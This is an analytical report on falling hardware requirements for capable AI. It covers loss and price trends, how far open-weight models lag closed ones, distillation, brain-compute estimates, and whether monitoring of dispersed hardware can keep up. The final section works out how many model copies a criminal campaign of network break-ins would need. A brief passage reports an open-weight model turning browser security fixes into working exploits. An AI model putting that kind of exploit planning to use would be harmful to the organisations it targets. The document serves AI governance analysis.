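In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a figure companies normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use it as a shared measure of progress. A later analysis of the data by the evaluation group METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

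Loss falls when a developer finds better methods or spends more computation on the same ones, but only better methods reduce the hardware others need to reach a given level. The sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not show that hardware requirements are also falling seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes an ordinary explanation for the timing: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity at once. If so, the fast rate partly reflects catching up and may not last.

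The measurements also have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through, which can shift the scores. He adds that loss barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest example: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

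That index shows no break in early 2026 to match the one in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing more tokens. The acceleration is good evidence that pretraining is improving quickly again, but it doesn't measure how much less hardware a fixed capability needs.

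### The price of a fixed score

Prices are closer to what AI users experience, and they have fallen faster than any of the hardware measures. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected token prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they had 138 prices for 93 models. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the price of reaching a given score fell by an estimated factor of 5 to 10 a year.

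The rate at which prices fell depended heavily on the level of performance. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7 in the lowest. The price of a new ability seems to fall quickly soon after it appears, then more slowly. The data for programming tasks covered only 19 models, too few to establish that prices had fallen at all.

Prices can fall without any change in the computation required. A company may accept a lower profit margin when a competitor appears. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this happened with mid-range models, where the price of closed models dropped suddenly but the price of open-weight models did not. Chips also get cheaper, so the same operations cost less. To remove both effects, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because any hosting company can offer them, and divided the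 fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. They estimate from the remainder that algorithmic progress in inference is about 3× a year.

Even that figure probably overstates the gain for someone with a desktop computer. Hosting companies have become better at serving many conversations at once, which doesn't help a single user. Mixture-of-experts designs save arithmetic but not memory, so a model can cost less per answer than its predecessor and still need a bigger machine. Energy use is closer to a physical measure. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that energy efficiency on unchanged hardware improved by a factor of 3.1 between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8× a year.

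Small differences between yearly rates become very large within a few years:

| Quantity | Improvement per year | After three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per watt, leading systems | 1.34× | 2.4× |
| Computing per dollar | about 1.4× | 2.7× |
| Training computation for a fixed loss, standard estimate | about 3× | 27× |
| Training computation for a fixed capability, Epoch AI author's guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1,000× (8× to 125,000×) |
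| Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5× to 10× | 125× to 1,000× |
| Algorithmic part of that price fall | about 3× | 27× |

Multiplying all of these together would count some gains twice, because the fall in prices already includes cheaper chips. A forecast that applies the 10× fall in prices to the size of the machine will be far off after three years.

### Who gets a capability first, and how long others take

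Pilz, Heim and Brown built a simple model of what greater efficiency does to the distribution of AI capabilities. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, the investment needed for a given level of performance falls, so more developers can reach it. This is called the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which is called the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they stay ahead and usually reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones.

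The delay before others can train an equivalent model follows from the rates. If the first developer spends C, another has a budget of B, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then

delay in years = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose the first developer spends $1 billion and the second has $1 million. If chips improve at 1.4× a year and training algorithms at 3×, g is 4.2 and the delay is 4.8 years. The delay falls to 2.6 years if algorithms improve at 10× a year, and rises to 6.7 years if they improve at 2×. Two past cases suggest a delay of 5 to 6 years, in the slower half of this range. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a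 factor of about 3.2 a year.

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same algorithms, but large companies keep some of theirs secret, which widens their lead. The lead also widens if the biggest gains appear only at large scale, because small budgets then benefit less than g suggests. Large companies have widened it further by raising their spending. Training computation for the most notable models has grown about 4.1× a year since 2010, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues.

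If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it, and the lag before others have the capability shrinks from years to however long the developer waits to publish. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe such a release as irreversible. The relevant delay for monitoring dispersed hardware is therefore usually the time until somebody releases comparable weights, plus the time until a comparable model fits on a small machine.

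During the delay, those with the best models can prepare. A company can use its model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before others find them with weaker models. Pilz, Heim and Brown doubt that this works in every field and say biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. A lead is also worth little once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best one no longer gives an advantage. Some harmful tasks may have a similar ceiling, because a method that already works does not need to be improved.

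Defenders can also have very little time in cybersecurity. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at costs of roughly $1,000.

The performance effect also appears in the market for open models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes closed models as constantly unlocking more valuable tasks while open ones remain in "a state of perpetual catch-up". This gap is reassuring only where the concern is how capable open models are relative to closed ones.

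### One gaming card and one laptop

The most direct evidence on consumer hardware comes from tracking how much models improve on a fixed machine. In 2025, Epoch AI compared models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which it priced at under $2,500, with the best models of any size. It used four measures: GPQA-Diamond, a broad exam called MMLU-Pro, a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and ratings from users who compare two anonymous answers. The small models matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier.

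For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the composite index when it came out in December 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 in July 2025, less than eight months later. It has 31 billion parameters and takes up around 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter. On the science questions alone, it scored slightly lower than o1, with 71% against 75%.

For each of five dates between May 2024 and May 2026, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* picks the smartest open-weight model that would run on Apple's most expensive laptop. A model counted if it fitted in 128 GB of memory after quantization and produced at least 5 tokens per second.

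| Date | Best model | Score on the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The dip in March 2025 comes from how the models were selected, since the better Qwen model would still have run on the laptop. All the scores are for unquantized versions run on a company's servers, so the models do slightly worse on the laptop.

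The article describes the rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice the pace of Moore's law. This does not make much sense, because another year at that rate would take the score to about 102 on a scale that ends at 100. Index points also don't measure a quantity the way a transistor count does, so there is no reason to assume that the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 40. The series does show that the ranking changed completely while the hardware stayed nearly the same.

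Memory is a sounder measure of the same progress, because a gigabyte doesn't change over time. In October 2025, the best model for this laptop scored 33 and took up 63 GB. By May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and took up 15 GB, less than a quarter of the memory. This is only one comparison, and a single unusually good model can distort it, but memory is much closer to the required hardware R than a price or an index score is. A 15 GB file also fits on many gaming cards and on laptops that cost a fraction of the one in the test.

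### Open-weight models at the end of 2026

The largest open-weight models are too big for one card or laptop, but they determine what a small group with a few strong machines can run. Once their weights are public, nobody can take back the capabilities they provide. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they lag behind closed models as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

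On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases had gaps in the same range, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

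Other measurements agree fairly well. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months on its own capabilities index, slightly more than the three months it reported earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three eras and compares models on benchmarks chosen for each. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first reliable software agents. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves in each era.

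Three eras with one or two comparisons in each are weak evidence for a law, and a forecast from the same kind of trend has already failed. Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated the shrinking gap to zero and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The gap has stayed at a few months for two years, growing when a closed laboratory makes an advance and shrinking when others copy it.

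These lags are measured from public release, but companies finish their models well before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. The time from when a capability first exists to when anyone can download it is therefore longer than the published lag. Governments could use those extra months, but only if companies tell them what the unreleased model can do.

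An open-weight model may also be too large to run at home. Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current leader, needed four high-end desktop machines. Running an equally capable model on a single gaming card takes further progress, and the 2025 figure of 6 to 12 months includes the time for that progress.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark by training it on similar questions. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to have been tuned this way, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than the measured one. For example, in its data, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond in April 2024. The original GPT-4, with about 130 times as many parameters, had scored 31% ten months earlier. But users who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated Phi-3 well below GPT-4, at 1,201 points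 against 1,275. The first model in the data that fits on one card and matches GPT-4's rating, Google's Gemma 2 27B, came two months after Phi-3.

A benchmark whose questions are secret is much harder to train for. *How far behind are open models?* therefore compares results on 9 public benchmarks and 8 private ones to estimate the effect of tuning. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones, so tuning may hide about four months of the true lag. Those four months are a large share of the lag, but they only delay the spread of a capability. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work.

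Small models also have less room for facts, since everything a model has memorised must fit in its weights. Reasoning skill seems to survive shrinking better. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, small enough for a phone, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in 2025, about the same as the full-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, it scored 52% to Sonnet's 77%. Slightly larger models with better training mostly close this gap. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had improved scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Neither exam tests obscure facts, though, and a specialised harmful task might require some. Users can make up for missing knowledge by giving the model documents to read, although small machines process prompts slowly.

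Small machines have more trouble with long tasks than with exam questions, because an agent's record of its work keeps growing. This is no longer much of an obstacle for large open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of task that models can complete half the time, and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

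Consumer machines are weaker on long tasks. On the 128 GB laptop, the larger models become barely usable once the context passes 64,000 tokens, and better performance tends to require more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching any fixed score had collapsed, but that running a benchmark on new models cost as much as before or more, because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length. A laptop that matches last year's frontier models on short questions may be further behind on a job that takes a day.

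The memory limit on Apple's laptops has stayed at 128 GB for three generations of chips, and quantization can shrink models only a little further. If the limit stays there, nearly all further progress on these machines has to come from making better use of the same number of parameters. The drop from 63 GB to 15 GB suggests that developers were still far from exhausting such improvements in 2026, but nobody knows how much more is possible. A higher memory limit in the next generation of laptops would let them run larger models even if the models themselves did not improve.

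### Distillation and the need for a larger teacher

Many of the best small models were developed with the help of larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, whereas a teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, or complete worked solutions to problems, so the student learns more from each example.

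Distillation can greatly reduce a model's size and the computation needed to train it. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the computation used to train the original. Distillation can also improve a model without changing its size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version trained on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model R1 that scored 62%.

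Distillation explains part of the fast rates above. The gain in efficiency looks enormous if only the student model's computation is counted, but the teacher model's training was necessary too. The Epoch AI author suspects that better data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of what the field calls algorithmic progress. He is not sure it explains that much, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast rates.

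Because of this dependence, controls on large training runs have some effect on what small machines can do. If nobody trained stronger models, students would eventually run out of better teachers. But published weights remain available after training stops, and a student can keep improving until it has learned most of what a model of its size can learn from them. A halt in December 2026 would have left everyone with Kimi K3.1 Pro as a teacher, which was about three months behind the best model any company was selling.

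## What the brain's 20 watts show about the minimum

Recent trends alone do not show how much further the hardware for a capable AI can shrink. People who expect it to shrink a great deal often point to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The brain's low power use is the first premise of the argument that monitoring will fail. The figure is sound, but its implications for AI hardware depend on how one translates a brain into computer terms, and published translations differ by a factor of 100,000.

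### The brain's energy budget

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg, or 2% of body weight, but uses about 20% of the oxygen a resting body consumes. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*, put this at 49 of 250 millilitres per minute. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 17 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives 400 kilocalories a day, or 19 watts. The 20-watt figure is rounded, and smaller adults may need only about 13 watts.

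According to *The restless brain*, a demanding task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% above its resting level. Researchers therefore work out how much energy thinking takes by adding up the energy used by the processes inside the brain, since they can't find it by comparing a busy brain with an idle one.

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses called spikes along their fibres. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, an arriving spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Faria-Pereira and Morais report an energy budget for grey matter, based on rats, in which synapses use 43% of the energy, spikes 17%, and keeping cells electrically charged between spikes 15%. The other 25% goes to housekeeping, such as building proteins and moving material around the cell. An earlier version put spikes at 47% because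 it relied on measurements of giant squid nerve fibres, which waste more energy.

Other estimates of the split between signalling and upkeep differ quite a lot. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, say only about half of the brain's energy goes directly on processing information. They blocked one upkeep process at a time in slices of young rats' brains and measured the change in oxygen use. Rebuilding the cells' internal scaffolding and making fats used the most energy. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites work in which upkeep takes only a quarter as much energy as signalling. On these two estimates, signalling would use between 10 and 16 of the brain's 20 watts.

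Most of that energy moves signals from place to place. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* attributes only 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. Moving data also takes much of the energy in computer chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures according to which fetching two numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. The full 20 watts is still the right number to compare with a computer's power use, because that also includes the energy for moving data.

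### Carlsmith's estimate

Neurons don't do arithmetic on stored numbers, so any figure in FLOP/s is a translation. The usual method is to count signalling events and decide how much arithmetic would stand in for each:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The standard source is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy based on conversations with more than 30 experts. What he calls the mechanistic method multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The method's main assumption is that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model can leave out most of the chemistry.

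The same limit has to cover learning, because brains can learn new tasks. Simple learning rules take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change to a synapse, and the methods that train artificial networks roughly double the computation needed to run them. Slow changes, such as growing new connections, happen too rarely to add much.

Carlsmith's functional method starts from a program that does one of the brain's tasks. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise around ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, and doing it as well as a person takes 100 times as much computation as the classifier. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls his inputs "very made-up" and gives the result less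 weight than the estimate from counting spikes. Estimates based on some recent models of the retina are higher, and he trusts them even less.

He also considers a limit method, which calculates how many operations physics would allow on the brain's energy budget, and a communication method, which estimates computing power from how much information the brain moves. He did not check the communication estimates.

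Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary below 10%. He compares estimating how much would be enough to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough for a new one. The answer may be reliable but still far above the minimum.

Carlsmith's estimate is uncertain. When he wrote, nobody had built a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his figure of 10^15 as its working number.

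Some estimates are much higher. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain at 10^18 operations per second, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18. The second paper multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron could physically fire. Real neurons average about one spike per second or fewer, so the result is a poor guide to how much computation thinking requires.

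### Byrnes's case for less, and Cannell's for more

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is already a generous estimate. He accepts Carlsmith's method but thinks the evidence favours the low end of each input: 10^14 synapses, a firing rate closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1, and about 1 FLOP per synaptic event. He also finds plausible a model in which neurons combine their inputs using only simple logic (AND and OR), which would take even less computation.

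He then argues that nobody would need to copy the neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far more computation. Imitations of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz, showed a similar difference. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it on a 3-gigahertz computer, while imperfect ones had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain's methods and writing them efficiently for a chip might save a factor of 100, though he admits he gives no justification for that number. His estimate is also for a mature program, a few years after people have learned how to build such a system.

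At 10^14 FLOP/s, one gaming card would do. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, performs about 8×10^13.

David Dalrymple, one of the researchers Carlsmith consulted, disagrees. He would allow about 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, or 10^17 for the whole brain, because he thinks learning depends on complicated chemistry that changes many times a second. He says his estimate would be much lower for a mind that does not learn. Current language models are closer to that case, since their weights stay fixed while they run.

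Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, accepts about 10^14 events per second but objects to the comparison with a graphics card. A card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to few of the others, so a card that treats the brain's wiring as a full grid spends most of its time multiplying by zero. He calculates that filling the gaps with zeros turns 10^14 synapses into 10^15, and that the card has to go through all of them 100 times a second, which takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

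His other objection is the bandwidth limit that slows language models on small machines. A single mind uses each weight once per step, so the card has to read about one byte for every operation. That requires 10^14 bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 reads 10^12, so speed alone would take a hundred cards. In a related discussion, Cannell estimates that holding a brain-sized network would take about 1,000. Those cards could then run about 1,000 copies of the same mind for little more than the cost of running one. If he is right, the smallest practical installation is a cluster that draws 45 to 450 kilowatts, and nobody could run a brain-sized mind on cards like these in a spare bedroom.

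Byrnes replies that the brain does not seem to get more thinking out of each operation than language models do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needs about 10^12 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts, that tenth would use about 3×10^12 FLOP in the third of a second that a thought might take. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many tokens make a thought, but it gives no sign that sparse wiring saves the brain much computation.

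Later models support part of each position. Mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.2 are also sparse, but they select the parameters for each token in blocks large enough for a graphics card to process efficiently. A sparse network can therefore run well on ordinary chips if its designers structure the sparsity to suit the hardware. But Cannell's point about bandwidth holds for today's machines and explains why a single user can use so little of an H100's arithmetic capacity.

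### How much memory a mind needs

The brain and a graphics card differ most in memory. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would take up 100 terabytes (TB), while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes (GB). *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates 59 to 590 TB for the whole brain, based on measurements suggesting that each synapse can store about 4.7 bits. The survey it uses covers 170 AI processors, none with more than 288 GB of memory. Even if an RTX 4090 could hold 59 TB, reading it all once would take about a minute.

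Byrnes thinks nearly all of this capacity is irrelevant, because a brain uses many synapses to hold each piece of knowledge. The parts of the visual cortex that detect edges must learn the same skill separately for each small patch of the field of view, whereas a computer can store it once and apply it everywhere. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

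He uses language models to estimate how much information the brain stores. GPT-3 would compress to perhaps 100 GB, and he guesses that it holds 100 times as much vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 GB. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the total is 10 GB, which is what a person would store at 100 bits per second over 25 years. He later said the total might be closer to 100 GB, which would no longer fit on one gaming card but would fit in a well-equipped desktop computer.

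One critic answered that this argument is circular, because it presupposes that a 2022 language model already had everything human language ability requires. Another possibility is that the spare capacity helps people learn quickly from few examples, perhaps by keeping track of many unlikely guesses in case one turns out to be right. Cannell argues that the most compact arrangement is never the one that runs fastest on the least energy, so a small file would take more time or energy to run.

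The models of 2026 are better evidence than any of these arguments. The quantized version of Kimi K3 that ran on four desktop computers took up 817 GB, about a seventieth of Olin-Ammentorp's lower figure for the brain, and Qwen3.6 27B took up 15 GB. Both do demanding work with text and code, so that work clearly doesn't need tens of terabytes. They are weaker evidence about learning on the job, which they do poorly and for which the brain's spare capacity may matter.

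### From FLOP/s to watts

An H100 performs about 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision. Dividing an estimate of the brain's computation per second by that number gives the power H100s would need for the same computation. The table also shows how long that power would take to fall to 20 watts, and to the 1.4 kilowatts that a standard American household circuit can supply continuously, if efficiency keeps improving 1.34× a year.

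| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | Power at H100 efficiency | Years to reach 20 watts | Years to fit one household circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7 watts | 0 | 0 |
| 10^14 | 70 watts | 4 | 0 |
| 10^15 | 700 watts | 12 | 0 |
| 10^17 | 70 kilowatts | 28 | 13 |
| 10^18 | 700 kilowatts | 36 | 21 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is 35 times as efficient as an H100, and chips would catch up about 12 years after the H100's 2022 launch, around 2034. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the brain a larger advantage, of 50 to 5,000 times, because it assumes that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second and that current AI hardware is slightly less efficient than an H100.

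The column for 20 watts hardly matters for monitoring, because someone who wants to run AI at home needs only a machine that the house can power. A household circuit supplies 70 times what a brain uses, and an electric car charger often supplies five times as much as that circuit. If the brain's computation is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s or less, a home could already power the hardware to match it when the H100 appeared. Only the estimates of 10^17 and above put that out of reach for another decade or so.

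Consumer chips are less efficient than the H100. An RTX 4090 draws 450 watts, and reaching 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic would take a dozen of them, drawing about 5.5 kilowatts in total. But the card is several times faster at the low-precision matrix arithmetic that AI uses. All of these figures assume that the processor stays busy, which it does not when one person runs one copy of a model.

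Comparing energy per word avoids the conversion to FLOP/s. People speak at about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with measurements of 12 language models on data-centre chips, counting two tokens to a word, and found that the models used less energy per word. They used less only because each chip was serving many users at once. An M3 Ultra desktop running DeepSeek V3.1 for one person uses up to 12 joules per token, or 24 per word, about four times as much as the brain.

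A word of expert analysis takes more work than a word of small talk. Someone who takes an eight-hour day to write 1,000 words spends nearly 600 joules of brain energy on each, and a model that reasons at length before answering also uses far more energy per word of the final text. Neither the person nor the computer can therefore be called more efficient overall. But a desktop computer is evidently not thousands of times less efficient than a person at producing text, as it would be if that work really required 10^17 FLOP/s.

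### Whether physics sets a limit

A computer that erases a bit has to give off some heat, however well its engineers design it. Landauer's principle sets the minimum at

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is 2.9×10^-21 joules, so one joule pays for about 3.5×10^20 erasures, and 20 watts pays for 7×10^21 per second.

Ordinary arithmetic erases several bits per operation. Carlsmith calculates that a 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, or 10^19 with multiplication circuits like today's. The lower figure is still 10,000 times his central estimate for the brain. He doesn't treat the limit as a strict ceiling on the brain's computation, because a machine can in theory avoid most erasures by making its steps reversible, and the brain's operations need not resemble FLOP.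 Still, several experts told him they were confident that the brain does far less than the limit allows.

Real chips will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient CMOS, the present kind of digital chip, can become. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably. Even a very simple 4-bit multiplication flips about 30 transistors, and a realistic chip may flip up to 3,000. The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between transistors, and the amount depends on the wires' length and the square of the voltage. The paper assumes that wires cannot be much shorter than 12 nanometres per transistor, or voltages lower than 0.1 volts.

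Combining these ranges gives a median limit of about 2.9×10^14 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision, roughly 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction. If efficiency improves 1.34× a year, chips would reach the median limit in 18 years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same limit to cap how cheap computing can become.

A chip at this limit could perform about 6×10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, which would make it about six times as efficient as the brain if Carlsmith's central estimate is right. If the brain instead does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, present chip technology will probably never match its efficiency, and the 28 years in the table will be too few. At 4-bit precision, which many models already use, the limit is about 10^17 operations per second on 20 watts, so even the top of Carlsmith's range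 would nearly fit.

None of this ensures that monitoring will keep working. A chip at the median limit, running on a household circuit, could perform about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, enough to match every estimate here except the highest. Ho and colleagues also exclude reversible chips, analogue chips and chips that store data where they process it. The brain stores memories in the same synapses that do its processing, so the limit does not apply to hardware designed the same way.

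The price of chips is a more serious obstacle than energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs around $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. Someone who wants to run AI at home is much more likely to be limited by the money they have for chips than by the capacity of their wiring.

### What the brain does not prove

The brain proves that a physical system can produce human-level thought on 20 watts, but engineers may not find a program that does the same. Carlsmith says repeatedly in his report that the right software may be very hard to create. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains, and neuroscientists still don't know what most brain circuits do.

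People who find the comparison persuasive can fairly reply that developers did not need to understand the brain to build language models, because training finds the program for them. The models that already run on laptops are direct evidence about small hardware, and that evidence doesn't depend on the brain. The brain comparison adds a reason to doubt that progress must stop just above the present level, though it doesn't show when further progress will come. Someone who rejects the comparison entirely still has to explain why models keep getting smaller.

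A brain uses much of its capacity for sight, smell and movement, which a program that plans a cyberattack could do without. A dangerous task may therefore need less computing than a whole brain does. But if the task needs the work of thousands of people, the figure for one brain is a poor guide to the total.

The brain's advantage is greatest in learning. Counting the whole body's 100 watts, 25 years of human life takes 22 megawatt-hours, which Olin-Ammentorp estimates is about the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at full speed would take about 900 times as much. So even if running a capable AI eventually takes no more energy than running a brain, training one may remain a large industrial job that inspectors can find.

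That could change if somebody discovered how to make machines learn as efficiently as people do. At 10^15 FLOP/s, thirty years of brain activity amounts to about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the former American order. A thousand H100s could do that much computation in about 12 days. This estimate leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so evolution must have passed on mostly a good way of learning and little knowledge, and engineers might also find a good way of learning.

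The energy needed to train a model also gives less protection than the figures suggest, because a model trained once can be copied any number of times. Each person, by contrast, has to spend decades learning, and nobody can copy the knowledge from one brain to another.

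## How much computing dangerous capabilities require

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but every copy needs hardware to run on. The required hardware R for a given danger is therefore the product of two numbers:

R = h × n

Here h is the amount of hardware needed to run one copy of the model, and n is the number of copies that must run at the same time to do the harm. Engineers can measure h, which is falling. But n has no fixed value, because it depends on the task, how quickly someone wants it done, and how often the model fails.

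Take a criminal who wants to break into many company networks. If N is the number of break-ins wanted, t the time one attempt takes, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and T the time available, then

n = (N × t) ÷ (p × T)

Suppose the criminal wants 1,000 break-ins, an attempt takes a day, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Finishing within a week takes about 1,430 copies, while finishing within a year takes about 27. With a model that succeeds seven times in ten, finishing within a week takes 204. Taking longer or using a better model can therefore reduce R even if h stays the same, though a slow campaign gives the victims time to notice and repair the flaw.

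The value of h depends on whether copies share hardware. The eight-chip server that Lambda tested can run GLM-5.2 for about thirty users at once, or roughly a quarter of a chip per copy. A copy running alone needs enough memory for the whole model. Forkast puts Kimi K3's weights at 1.4 TB, which would fill 18 H100s, or four high-end desktop computers after quantization. So somebody who scatters copies to hide them usually needs much more hardware per copy than a company with a data centre does.

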